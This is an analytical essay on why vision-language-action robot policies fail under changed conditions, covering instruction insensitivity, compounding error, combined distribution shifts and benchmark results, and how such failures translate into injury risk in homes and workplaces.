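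Rewording instructions greatly lowers the success rate on tasks where the robot needs them. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of runs on the Object suite but only 53.2% on the Goal suite, where the robot does need the instructions.

Lian and colleagues trace the problem to how people collect demonstrations. An operator usually repeats one task in one scene, so the scene predicts the instruction. They express the consequence as an inequality, where v is the picture, ℓ the instruction and a the action:

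I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left-hand side measures how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other once the picture is known. The right-hand side measures how uncertain the instruction remains once the picture is known. If each picture appears with only one instruction, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is also zero and the demonstrations contain no evidence that the instruction matters.

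One remedy works while the robot is running. Fang and colleagues compute a movement with the instruction (a₁) and one without it (a₀), then exaggerate the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

With ω = 1 this is the ordinary policy, and a larger ω gives the instruction more weight. In the stronger version, a separate network trained only on pictures supplies a₀. This version cut the share of π0.5's runs in which the robot did the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%, but raised success on the new instructions only from 13.2% to 21.7%.

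LangForce instead changes the training to reward movements that carry information about the instruction beyond what can be inferred from the picture. On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark whose scenes look different from those in training, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% with the same training demonstrations.

The evidence on language comes mostly from simple commands. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of the internals of VLAs, also finds them insensitive to language, but notes that its test prompts were very basic. It suggests stronger tests with several objects and actions, such as picking up a red cup and putting it behind a blue bowl.

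### Control

Even a policy that has found the right object makes small errors, and each error affects its next observation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task takes T steps and, in situations the demonstrations cover, the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step. Each wrong step counts as one error.

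1. Until its first mistake, the robot stays where a demonstrator would have been, so the error rate ε applies. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε.
2. That mistake may take the robot somewhere no demonstration went. Training did not constrain the policy there, so in the worst case this step and all later ones are wrong, which costs T − t + 1.
3. Multiplying the chance by the cost and adding up all the steps gives εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε, or εT(T + 1)/2.

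The general bound is somewhat larger because it treats ε as an average over the task. If all the mistakes fall on the first step, their probability there is Tε and the cost is T, which gives T²ε. With J for the expected total cost and π* for the demonstrator, the bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

If errors did not compound, a 120-step task with an error rate of one in a thousand would average 0.12 wrong steps per run. With compounding, the sum in step 3 gives about 7. Doubling the task to 240 steps raises the average without compounding to 0.24 and the sum with compounding to about 29.

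This is a worst case, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach it. Whether a robot comes close to it depends largely on how easily its mistakes can be undone. A gripper that drifts a centimetre can move back, but a robot that knocks over a cup may face a scene unlike any in its demonstrations. A new starting pose puts the arm off the demonstrated paths before it has made any mistake, which probably helps explain why this change lowered the older models' performance so much.

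Ross and colleagues propose a remedy, DAgger, that collects data where the learner goes wrong. The policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reached, and the developers retrain the policy on the old and new data together. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the expected total error grows only in proportion to T. However, somebody has to provide all those corrections.

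The proof treats each action as either right or wrong, but a robot's movements vary continuously and are nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that seem easy to control. Ordinary behavioural cloning avoids the problem if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies the two countermeasures in its title.

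A robot carrying out an action chunk cannot correct its course, so chunking seems an odd countermeasure. The usual explanation for why it helps is that a robot consulting its policy once every 20 steps makes a twentieth as many decisions, so errors have fewer chances to build up. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) tested this and other explanations on 90 LIBERO tasks.

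Lazzati and colleagues trained a policy with chunks of 20 steps and measured how well it predicted human actions in demonstrations it had not seen. Its predictions were best when it used the picture from ten steps earlier instead of the current one, which suggests that the human operators were reacting with a delay. The researchers then made the robot compute a new action at every step from an old picture. This worked at least as well as carrying out whole chunks, so the benefit did not come from committing to a sequence. Where the delay did not explain the whole benefit, they found that a chunked policy behaves like a group of policies using pictures of different ages, which makes it more robust.

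LIBERO barely tests how much acting on old images slows a robot's reactions, because its objects normally stay put until the robot moves them. If someone moves a cup, a robot with a ten-step delay starts to respond ten steps later. For a robot that executes actions in chunks, the lag depends on when in the chunk the cup moves. A robot can therefore score well in a still scene and react slowly around people.

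### Self-knowledge

A VLA has no built-in tendency to slow down in an unfamiliar kitchen, as a person usually would. It learns which action goes with a given input, π(a | o, q, ℓ), but its training objective does not include how common that input was in the training data, P_train(o, q, ℓ). The network outputs a movement for any image it receives, including one unlike its training data.

OpenVLA outputs a probability for each of the 256 bins, but these add up to one for any picture, including a black frame. A high probability for one bin roughly means that the movement was the same in the training examples the network treats as similar to the current input. If the robot reached for the alphabet soup in every demonstration of a scene, the network may give that movement a high probability even when the instruction is to pick up the butter.

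Other designs also lack a reliable measure of uncertainty. OpenVLA-OFT outputs the movement directly as numbers. A flow-matching policy can generate several movements for one picture, but they may differ only because the demonstrators passed an obstacle on different sides. RIPT-VLA, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra reinforcement learning, estimates how widely its actions should vary so that it can try alternatives during practice. That estimate also comes from training, so it may be wrong in an unfamiliar room.

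Developers can add a check outside the policy as a substitute. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a monitor that checks whether successive action chunks agree and whether the task is progressing, without needing examples of failure. ReGuide compares where the planned movements lead with the position of the named object, which would catch the mix-up of butter and soup if that position is correct. Both methods check the robot's behavior for signs of trouble, but neither gives the policy a measure of how unfamiliar the scene is.

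### Planning

In designs with a separate planner, a failure can arise even when the planner and the controller each work as intended. A language model may choose a sensible step, such as grasping a cup, that the arm can't carry out because a dish rack blocks the gripper. The planner can also receive false information from the controller. If a grasping skill reports success whenever the gripper closes, the planner will send the arm to the sink even after it has missed the cup.

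Small risks also accumulate in a plan. If finding, grasping, carrying and releasing the cup each succeed 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole sequence succeeds about 81% of the time. A planner that knows only which skills exist cannot account for this. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* therefore estimates a whole skill sequence's chance of success and searches for the sequence with the highest chance. It finds that a language model needs such a check when the geometry of one step affects another. For example, how the robot grasps a tool can determine whether it can use the tool afterwards.

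Butter-Bench, a 2025 benchmark from the company Andon Labs, tests the planning half almost in isolation. A language model directs a robot vacuum cleaner through household errands related to delivering butter, so failures are weak evidence about fine motor control. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had most trouble with spatial plans of several steps and with social understanding, such as waiting for someone to confirm they had taken the butter. A model trained specifically to reason about physical space did no better. Much stronger language models have come out since, so the 40% describes the models of 2025. A better planner would still need information about what its controller can do.

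### Architecture or data

Developers can try to fix these faults by redesigning the network or by training it on more varied data. The inequality above supports using more varied data, because a new network trained to imitate the demonstrations cannot learn that instructions matter if nothing in them shows it. Fei and colleagues' retraining of OpenVLA-OFT also supports this view, since varied demonstrations raised the model's overall score with no change to its design.

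The retraining helped little with starting poses, which the new data left out. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that covering more factors takes more work, and that models still fail on combinations the data leaves out. Seven factors with five settings each give 78,125 combinations. Varied scenes may not remove shortcuts either. Lian and colleagues trained a model without instructions on two large, diverse collections of real robot data. Its training error was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for a model trained with instructions. They call the two errors comparable, though the first is more than 50% higher.

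Arguments for redesign often focus on world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change when the robot acts. A network that can predict the next picture must represent where objects are and what the arm does to them, so it should rely less on a memorised path. The 2026 results give this some support. Of the world models tested, LingBot-VA handled changes during a run well and ΔWAM handled new starting poses well, but each did badly in some tests with a moved camera. An earlier world model, WorldVLA, scored only 25.0% overall in Fei and colleagues' 2025 tests, but it had no wrist camera, so its result is weak evidence against world models in general.

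Memory should help when the current picture leaves out something important, such as whether the robot has already added the salt. UniVLA takes its recent actions as input, partly to help with long tasks. It performed best of the ten models Fei and colleagues tested on new starting poses. But on the long tasks of LIBERO-Plus, it succeeded in only 39.9% of runs, compared with 66.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, which doesn't take its recent actions as input. The models differ in too many other ways for these results to isolate the effect of memory.

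Reinforcement learning lets a policy practise in the situations its own mistakes create, where imitation learning is weakest. Kowshik and colleagues showed in 2026, using a two-armed robot, that this practice can repair a brittle policy for a particular task. It did not produce general robustness in RIPT-VLA, which scored 68.4% on LIBERO-Plus, slightly below the 69.6% of the OpenVLA-OFT model it started from. Practice in unchanged scenes does not train a policy to handle a change in camera position.

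Comparisons that change only the data or only the design are more informative than rankings of finished models. Varied data added 11.6 points on LIBERO-Plus with the design fixed, and LangForce's changes to the network and its training added 11.3 points on SimplerEnv with the data fixed. Because the benchmarks differ, the similar gains don't mean the two approaches are equally good, but each can clearly help without the other.

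Whether to broaden the demonstrations or change the design depends on the failure. Narrow demonstrations explain most of the failures with language and much of the trouble with object positions. More demonstrations will not make a policy flag an unfamiliar scene, because current designs have no output for doing so. Compounding error involves both data and design, since DAgger and reinforcement learning reduce it by changing which situations the policy learns from.

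## What happens when skills or changes are combined

The second premise of the argument for testing is that real settings change several conditions at once, and that nobody can predict the result from tests that change one condition at a time. The first claim needs little defence, since moving a robot from a laboratory to a family's kitchen changes the light, the worktop, the objects on it and the camera's height above it all at once. The second is harder to judge because it depends on how failures combine.

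### Two abilities with similar names

Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations to put a cup in the sink and a plate on the drying rack. Its owner asks it to put the cup on the rack. The robot has handled the cup and reached the rack, but never in the same demonstration. If it succeeds, it has some compositional generalization. Later, the owner asks it to put the cup in the sink, a task it knows well, but a lamp is on and someone has bumped the camera. If the robot drops the cup beside the sink, it lacks compositional robustness.

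Another robot might have the opposite profile. It puts the cup in the sink under any lamp and from any camera position, but when its owner asks it to put the cup on the rack, it still puts the cup in the sink.

The second premise and Fei and colleagues' results on simultaneous changes are both about robustness, although Fei and colleagues use the term "compositional generalization". Generalization still matters to the argument, because owners of a general-purpose robot will ask it to do tasks that no tester tried.

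### New tasks from familiar skills

Language models combine skills they have learned with little trouble. A model that can translate into French and write JSON, a format for structured data, can write a French translation in JSON. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026), which announces a successor to π0.5, compares robot models to language models in this way and claims "the first signs of compositional generalization" in a robot model.

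π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on recordings from many robots, on videos of people and on runs by earlier policies, including failed runs. Imitating failures would normally make a policy worse. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7*, the accompanying paper, how they avoided this. They labelled recordings with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and the places where the robot made a mistake. They also added a short text for the current step, such as "open the fridge door", and pictures of how the scene should look at the end of that step. During training they left out parts of this information at random, so that the model could work with whatever it received.

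In use, the operator requests high quality and no mistakes. A planning model writes the text for each step, and an image model draws the pictures. The policy can therefore receive a new task as a series of smaller steps, each of which may resemble something in its training data.

In the best-known example, a person told a Physical Intelligence robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company had collected no demonstrations of cooking with one. The robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through one step at a time. The company then trained the planning model on those coaching sessions, and the robot could do the task without a coach. Nobody had to steer it by remote control at any stage.

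Physical Intelligence then searched the training data for the source of this ability. It found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, and some data from DROID, a public collection of recordings made with a different arm. The company thinks these recordings differ so much from the new behaviour that the model must have composed it from parts.

This is open to doubt. The company acknowledges that relevant recordings are hard to find in such a large training set, so the search could have missed some. The related recordings also cover one of the less familiar parts of the job, pushing the basket in, and putting a vegetable in a container is an ordinary robot task. A sceptic could say that the robot reused two skills it had already learned and the coach supplied the order. The model did not finish the one run in which it had to work out the order itself. Retraining it without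 the air-fryer recordings would help to separate these explanations.

The dispute is partly about degree, because any recombination draws on learned behaviors. If the training data had contained nothing resembling an air fryer, success would have required inventing a new behavior. It remains unclear how much of the task each learned behavior already covered, and this cannot be determined from two recordings found after a long search.

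Shirt folding is a cleaner case of compositional generalization because π0.7 had trained on both the task and the robot, and only the pairing was new. The training data included folding by a small two-armed robot and other tasks by a pair of heavy UR5e industrial arms, but no folding by the UR5e arms. π0.7 folded shirts with them anyway. The two robots differ so much in size and layout that replaying the recorded movements would not have worked. The model's developer also asked the expert operators who had recorded the original folding data to try the task on the UR5e arms for the first time. They averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots, and π0.7 matched their success rate. However, a person's first attempts on an unfamiliar machine are a modest standard for a product, and the results come from the developer itself.

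Other models showed much less of this ability in controlled tests. Zhang and colleagues took LIBERO tasks that the models had learned and replaced the destination, the object to pick up or the surrounding scene, one at a time. They ran 200 trials for each kind of replacement. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Original tasks | New destination | New target object | New scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
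| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| π0 | 86.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| π0.5 | 94.0 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 41.0 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 39.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 0.0 |

A fourth kind of test went beyond recombination by using objects the models had never seen. With those trials included, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 14.0% and π0.5 averaged 39.0%. X-VLA did nearly as well as π0.5 with a new destination but never succeeded in a new scene, so a good score on one kind of recombination doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

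*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a wider set of new tasks. Its simulated benchmark has 270 scenarios, divided equally among six abilities such as visual perception and spatial reasoning. The models averaged 32.9% on scenarios that keep to the task structures and layouts of LIBERO, on which developers had trained them, and 7.2% on scenarios that depart from those structures and layouts. SimpleVLA-RL scored 8.0% overall, although its developers report 99.1% on LIBERO. π0.5 scored highest, at 57.0%, and the next-best model scored 33.6%.

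The lowest scores came from unfamiliar tasks that need several skills in a row. The average was 2.8%. Nine of the 12 models never succeeded, while π0.5 scored 22.0%.

This result shows that most of the models are far from doing long household jobs unaided, but it is weaker evidence that they specifically can't combine skills. The models averaged about 8% on the other five abilities in unfamiliar settings. If two skills each work 8% of the time and fail independently, a task that needs both will succeed less than 1% of the time. The benchmark also stops each run at 1.1 times the average number of steps a person needs, so a robot can fail just by being slow.

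### Working out what two changes should do

To say that two changes interact, a researcher first needs a prediction of what would happen if they did not. Let s₀ be the success rate with nothing changed, s₁ and s₂ the rates under each change alone, and s₁₂ the rate under both. Each change leaves the policy with a fraction of its normal success, s₁/s₀ or s₂/s₀. If the changes act independently, the fractions multiply:

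s₁₂ = s₀ × (s₁/s₀) × (s₂/s₀) = s₁s₂/s₀

Fei and colleagues provide the figures to test this prediction for one model. They ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of six LIBERO-Plus changes and 2,000 times under each of the 15 possible pairs. They left out reworded instructions because the model largely ignores its instructions. With a new background it succeeded in 85.75% of runs, and with a moved camera in 57.3%. Its success rate without changes, in their main comparison, was 97.1%. The predicted rate with both changes is therefore

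0.8575 × 0.573 / 0.971 = 0.506

or 50.6%. The model actually succeeded in 37.7% of runs, 12.9 points fewer. With a changed starting pose alone it succeeded 39.1% of the time. The same formula predicts 23.1% for a moved camera and a changed starting pose together, and the result was 19.05%. These predictions, like those in the table below, are arithmetic from the published rates and do not appear in the paper.

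Fei and colleagues use a different measure, which turns out to give the same verdict. They pool the successes from all four conditions (no change, each change alone and both) and calculate the covariance between the two changes among those successes. With T = s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + s₁₂, the measure is

Δ = s₁₂/T − [(s₁ + s₁₂)/T] × [(s₂ + s₁₂)/T]

The term s₁₂/T is the share of successes that occurred with both changes present. The bracketed terms are the shares that occurred with each change present, whether or not the other was. Putting everything over T² gives a numerator of s₁₂T − (s₁ + s₁₂)(s₂ + s₁₂). When this is multiplied out, the terms s₁s₁₂, s₂s₁₂ and s₁₂² cancel, which leaves

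Δ = (s₀s₁₂ − s₁s₂) / T²

Since T² is always positive, Δ is negative exactly when s₀s₁₂ is less than s₁s₂. This means s₁₂ is below s₁s₂/s₀, the value predicted by multiplying the fractions. Δ is about −0.016 for the background and camera, and about −0.009 for the camera and starting pose.

All 15 pairs fell short of the prediction, by 3.4 to 12.9 points and by 6.6 on average. In the paper's test, 12 of the 15 shortfalls were statistically significant at the 5% level, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. The other three pairs combined lighting with layout, background or starting pose.

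### A different rule gives a different verdict

Multiplying fractions is one way to predict the combined effect of changes that don't interact. Another is to add up the percentage points lost to each change. Moving the camera lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 39.8 points, and changing the starting pose lowers it by 58.0. The total, 97.8 points, is more than the model's success rate without either change, so the predicted rate is slightly below zero. The model achieved 19.05%, which is much better than expected under this rule.

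A third prediction is that changes don't compound, so a pair is no worse than the more harmful of its two changes. If that were true, developers would only need to test single changes. The table compares the three predictions with the results for six of the pairs, in per cent.

| Pair of changes | Fractions multiplied | Losses added | More harmful change alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 50.6 | 46.0 | 57.3 | 37.70 |
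| Background and sensor noise | 63.1 | 60.2 | 71.5 | 51.05 |
| Lighting and camera | 48.4 | 42.3 | 57.3 | 39.65 |
| Layout and lighting | 60.7 | 56.8 | 71.8 | 57.20 |
| Sensor noise and starting pose | 28.8 | 13.5 | 39.1 | 22.15 |
| Camera and starting pose | 23.1 | −0.7 | 39.1 | 19.05 |

The data rule out the third idea for this model, because each of the 15 pairs did at least nine points worse than its more harmful change alone. When the losses are added, seven pairs did worse than predicted and eight did better. All 15 look like harmful interactions only under multiplication.

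The conclusion that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable" is therefore stronger than these figures support. Multiplying the single-change results puts the 15 pairs in almost the right order of difficulty. Every estimate is too optimistic, but subtracting a flat seven points from each brings them all within six points of the actual result. That correction benefits from hindsight, and it comes from one narrowly trained model that might not resemble others. Even so, single-change tests were a useful guide to the average effect of two changes on this model.

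*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives a further reason to keep testing changes one at a time. The team built a simulated benchmark of 19 tasks and 11 factors, and also tested policies on a physical robot. The factors had the same order of difficulty in both settings. A developer can therefore use fairly cheap simulated tests to learn which conditions are likely to cause the most trouble on a real machine. However, the order of difficulty doesn't show how often a policy will succeed when several conditions change at once.

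### The same starting states under one change and under six

Readers cannot tell from average success rates which runs failed. Suppose a robot succeeds from 75% of its starting states in dim light and from 75% with a tilted camera. If it fails from the same starting states in both tests, it passes both tests from the other 75%. If the two sets of failures do not overlap, it passes both from only 50%. Even from a starting state where it passes both tests, the robot may fail when dim light and a tilted camera are combined.

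In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They fixed 400 starting states, ten for each of 40 LIBERO tasks. From each state, a policy made six runs, each changing one thing: the camera, the lighting, the robot's starting pose, the image quality, the accuracy of the motors or the wording of the instruction. A seventh run combined the same six changes. They repeated this for six policies at three levels of severity. At the strongest level, a change could move the camera 28 degrees around the scene or start the hand 21 centimetres from its usual place. Changes at the mildest level were a quarter as large.

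They count two kinds of surprise. In an emergent failure, the policy passes all six single-change runs but fails the joint run. In a compensated success, it fails at least one single-change run but passes the joint run.

At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT had an emergent failure from 13.5% of the starting states and a compensated success from 13.75%. These nearly cancelled out, so the share of starting states that survived all six single changes differed by only 0.25 points from the share that survived the joint run. Comparing only these two averages would hide the effect of combining the changes, which switched the outcome for 109 of the 400 starting states. The policy VLA-JEPA had the largest share of switched outcomes, 34.5%, also at medium severity.

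Many of the compensated successes are probably due to chance. A starting state must produce six successes to count as robust to single changes, but the joint condition requires only one. If the changes had no effect and every run had a 95% chance of success, about 25% of starting states would still produce a compensated success, and about 4% would produce an emergent failure. A compensated success is therefore poor evidence that two changes cancelled each other out.

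To check for randomness, Sawada and Kasahara repeated the whole evaluation for the three policies whose outputs have a random element. The rates of emergent failure and compensated success moved by less than three points, but pure chance would also give stable rates. OpenVLA-OFT is better evidence because its outputs have no random element, yet its outcomes still switched from more than a quarter of its starting states. Small differences can determine whether even a predictable policy succeeds or fails, as the two-degree camera shifts in *RoboCasa-Shift* did.

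Emergent failures matter more for safety, because the robot would have passed single-change tests in those situations. With mild changes, VLA-JEPA failed 13% of its joint runs, and three quarters of those failures were emergent. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| VLA-JEPA, mild changes | Passed the joint run | Failed the joint run |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all six single-change runs | 313 | 39 |
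| Failed at least one | 35 | 13 |

Starting states that passed all six single-change tests failed the joint run less often than the others (11% compared with 27%). Most of the joint failures still came from states that had passed all six, because there were many more of them. A tester who relied only on the single-change tests would have missed these failures.

Combining changes did not always make performance worse overall. In 10 of the 18 pairings of policy and severity, chance is unlikely to explain the net difference between surviving the six changes separately and surviving them together. At medium severity, VLA-JEPA did 11 points worse when the changes were combined, and the difference remained when the researchers repeated the evaluation. SmolVLA, a small model, did 5.5 points better at the same severity, but that difference was no longer clear in the repeat.

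Under six medium changes at once, OpenVLA-OFT did better than the product of its success rates under each change alone, although it fell short of the prediction for every pair. Much of this difference could come from the formula. Sawada and Kasahara multiply the six rates without dividing by the policy's normal success rate, so a starting state that the policy can never handle lowers the prediction six times. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96.7% of their unchanged runs, so even six harmless changes would give a prediction of only 82%. Correcting for this would multiply their prediction by about 1.18, which might put it above the observed success rate.

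The experiment cannot show which changes cause an emergent failure, since it combines all six at once and tests no pairs. It also reveals little about policies that fail under a single change. PredVLA, a tiny model, collapsed when the researchers reworded its instructions, which left almost no success for the other changes to reduce. It succeeded in at most 1.2% of the runs that combined all six changes.

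### Combinations chosen to be severe

The steepest drops in success come from the robustness tests in VLA-GAUGE. Xiao and colleagues score each model by the percentage of its normal success that it keeps under a combination of changes, so 100 means no loss. They group the changes by whether they affect what the robot sees, how the scene is arranged, or how accurately the robot moves.

The first combination makes two changes in the movement category, adding noise to the robot's actions and altering its starting state. The second makes four changes across two categories: a larger or smaller target object, action noise, a shifted image and a camera at a different height. The third makes eight changes across all three categories, including partly blocked images and a new background. The average score across the 12 models fell from 16.5 on the first combination to 8.5 on the second and 2.9 on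 the third. The table gives five of the models' scores on each combination and their success rates in per cent on the unchanged tasks.

| Model | Success without changes | Score, 2 changes | Score, 4 changes | Score, 8 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.0 | 43.0 | 17.7 | 4.9 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 33.6 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 3.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 24.3 | 10.3 | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| X-VLA | 22.9 | 52.4 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
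| GR00T N1.5 | 14.2 | 14.1 | 17.6 | 7.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 22.3 | 16.5 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

Xiao and colleagues selected these combinations for severity, so the average of 2.9 does not estimate how a robot would do in an ordinary kitchen. They first tested 268 settings one at a time on 18 scenarios, using the two models that had done best on the unchanged tasks, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA. They kept the settings that lowered performance the most or best separated the two models, and built candidate combinations from them. For each number of categories, they then chose the combination that most consistently lowered both models' performance without reducing both to zero.

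The fall from 16.5 to 2.9 is also weak evidence of interaction. The number of changes rises from two to four to eight along with the number of categories, so the results cannot show which of the two matters. Independent changes could account for the whole fall. If each of eight changes left a model with 64% of its success, all eight together would leave it with 2.8%. Some changes on their own left far less than 64%. Depending on the setting, a different starting state alone cut the two reference models' average score to between 13.6 and 89.0.

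π0.5's lead shrinks when conditions change. Averaged over the three combinations it scored 21.9, only slightly above X-VLA's 18.9, although it had succeeded on more than twice as many of the unchanged tasks. X-VLA had the best score of all when only the robot's movements and starting state changed, and one of the worst in the other two combinations. GR00T N1.5 came first under eight changes, but 7.7% of a 14.2% success rate is roughly one success in a hundred attempts. The selection may also have favoured other models in the ranking, since the combinations were the ones that hurt π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA most.

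### Training on combinations

If models fail only because their training data never combines several changes, training on combinations should help. Xiao and colleagues tested this with π0.5 and the combination of four changes. They found 56 scenarios in which all 12 models had failed every time under combined changes, and set 11 aside for testing. For each of the other 45, they made four variants by altering one of the four changes at a time. They collected 50 successful runs for each of these scenarios and variants, 11,250 in all, and trained π0.5 further on them.

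π0.5's score on the 11 reserved scenarios rose by 31.8 points. Training it instead on the LIBERO-Plus data, which varies one factor at a time, raised the score by 10.9 points, even though that data contains more successful runs.

The comparison supports training on combinations, but it has two limitations. Xiao and colleagues trained and tested on the same four kinds of change, so the gain may not extend to other combinations. The LIBERO-Plus data includes camera changes but no action noise, shifted images or resized target objects. The gain from training on it may have been smaller because it lacks three of the four changes, rather than because it presents changes one at a time. A fairer comparison would use a data set with the same four changes, each applied separately.

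A separate copy of π0.5 was trained on targeted data from new tasks, and its average success rose by 72.4 points on six reserved scenarios. Spatial reasoning improved by 83.0 points, but tasks that combine several skills remained harder to fix and improved by only 32.4.

### When single-change tests mislead

A bad result on a single change is usually enough to reject a policy. UniVLA succeeded in 3.8% of runs when its camera was moved at the strongest level in Sawada and Kasahara's tests. That is enough to show that it isn't ready for a kitchen where the camera might move, without also testing it in dimmer light. Among the pairs that Fei and colleagues tested, adding a second change never brought the average success rate back up.

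Good results on individual changes are a less reliable guide to performance under combined changes, even if the changes don't interact. Suppose a policy keeps 95% of its normal success rate under each of six changes. Under all six at once, it would keep only about 74%. The pairs tested with OpenVLA-OFT suggest that the true figure could be lower still. Meeting a separate pass mark for each change is therefore weak evidence that the policy will work well in a home where they all occur.

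Single-change tests are most misleading when testers use them to decide which factors to ignore. Of the six changes in the OpenVLA-OFT experiment, a new background did the least damage on its own, but it was involved in the two largest shortfalls among the 15 pairs, once with a moved camera and once with sensor noise. A tester with a limited budget who saw only the single-change results would probably drop the background first. Only a joint test can show that a factor that is nearly harmless alone makes another one considerably worse.

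A defensible version of the second premise is that single-change tests can rule a policy out and give a rough, probably too high, estimate of its average performance under two changes. They cannot show that the policy will succeed in a particular situation where several changes occur together. This justifies some joint testing, particularly of factors that look harmless, but not the stronger claim that single-change results are useless for predicting performance under combined changes. The evidence on joint changes comes from simulated arms and tasks based on LIBERO, so the size of the effect on a physical robot is still uncertain.

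## When a failed task becomes a danger

The third premise is that some of these failures can hurt people. That possibility is easy to accept, since a robot arm that can lift a full pan can also injure a hand. How strongly the premise supports the argument depends on how often failures are dangerous, how severe the injuries are, and whether dangerous failures become more common when conditions change.

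Finishing a task and endangering someone are separate outcomes, so a run can end in four ways. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, score robots on this basis. For a robot told to put a cup in the sink, the four outcomes might be:

- Safe success: the cup is in the sink and nothing else has happened.
- Hazardous success: the cup is in the sink, but the arm struck someone's hand on the way.
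- Harmless failure: the gripper misses the cup and the arm stops.
- Hazardous failure: the gripper misses the cup and the arm sweeps a knife off the counter.

A success rate combines the first two outcomes into one number and leaves out the difference between the other two.

### Two robots that succeed 90% of the time

Suppose two household robots each attempt 100 tasks a day and succeed at 90. One stops when it fails, while the other closes its gripper on nothing, carries on towards the sink and pushes against whatever is in the way. If the second robot keeps moving for 20 seconds after each failure, it spends over three minutes a day, or about 20 hours a year, making movements that no longer fit the scene. A buyer comparing only success rates would think the two robots were equally good.

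A VLA without a separate monitor tends to behave like the second robot, because its training gives it no general way to recognise that it has failed. *SentryVLA* (2026) describes trials in which π0 controlled a physical UR5 arm near the edge of its workspace. The arm kept going until its built-in safety system triggered a protective stop.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) tested seven VLAs in a different simulator from the one that produced their training images. All seven failed completely, even with standard lighting and objects. Six mostly missed the object they were supposed to grasp. The seventh, SmolVLA, collided with the table or an obstacle in 66 of 68 scenarios.

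Stopping can also be dangerous. A robot may freeze while its gripper is closed on a finger or while it is holding a pan of hot oil above a child, and a two-legged robot may fall if it loses power.

### How engineers define risk

Safety engineers define risk as the severity of a possible harm combined with the probability that it occurs. That probability depends on how often something dangerous happens, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they can get out of the way. For a robot whose movements might hit someone, a simple version is

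contacts per day = n × h × e × (1 − a)

where n is the number of tasks attempted per day, h the share of attempts that include a dangerous movement, e the chance that someone is within reach at that moment, and a the chance that the person avoids contact. An assessor then judges severity separately, because a bruise and a fractured skull each count as one contact.

The table applies this formula to one brittle policy in three places. The inputs are invented to show how the calculation works.

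| | Caged cell | Warehouse aisle | Kitchen with a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per day | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| Attempts with a dangerous movement | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that someone is within reach | 0.1% | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of avoiding contact | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Average time between contacts | 11 years | 400 days | 133 days |

The kitchen robot attempts a tenth as many tasks as the one in the aisle but hits someone three times as often. The severity of an injury also depends on the setting. A movement at adult waist height may be level with a child's face. In the cage, contact is rare, but a technician clearing a jam may have no room to retreat, and the arm may be much heavier.

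Using the same value of h for all three places probably understates the risk in the kitchen. Engineers can keep the lighting, the camera and the position of every part constant in a caged cell, so the policy stays close to its training conditions, while a family at home moves lamps and bumps cameras. If these changes made dangerous movements four times as common, the average time between contacts in the kitchen would fall to 33 days. Brittleness and exposure therefore tend to be highest in the same places, which makes brittle robots a particular concern in homes.

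Published collision rates often leave out some of these quantities. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that the meaning of a collision rate depends on its denominator, and recommends that benchmarks specify whether they count collisions per episode, per metre travelled, per operating hour, per attempt to handle an object or per opportunity for contact.

A robot can also reduce a person's exposure to other dangers. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the co-founder of Noble Machines describes the dangers people face working near toxic chemicals and heavy machinery. The company is developing a humanoid for mines and construction sites. A full assessment would count the injuries such a robot prevents.

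### From a wrong movement to an injury

A robot can most directly cause harm by hitting someone or clamping part of their body. Clamping is often worse because a person pinned against a counter can't move away from the force. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 303 incidents between people and robots in which unexpected activation accounted for over 60%. It also cites a study of robot accidents that includes finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. These studies show the injuries robots can cause, but not how often learned policies cause them.

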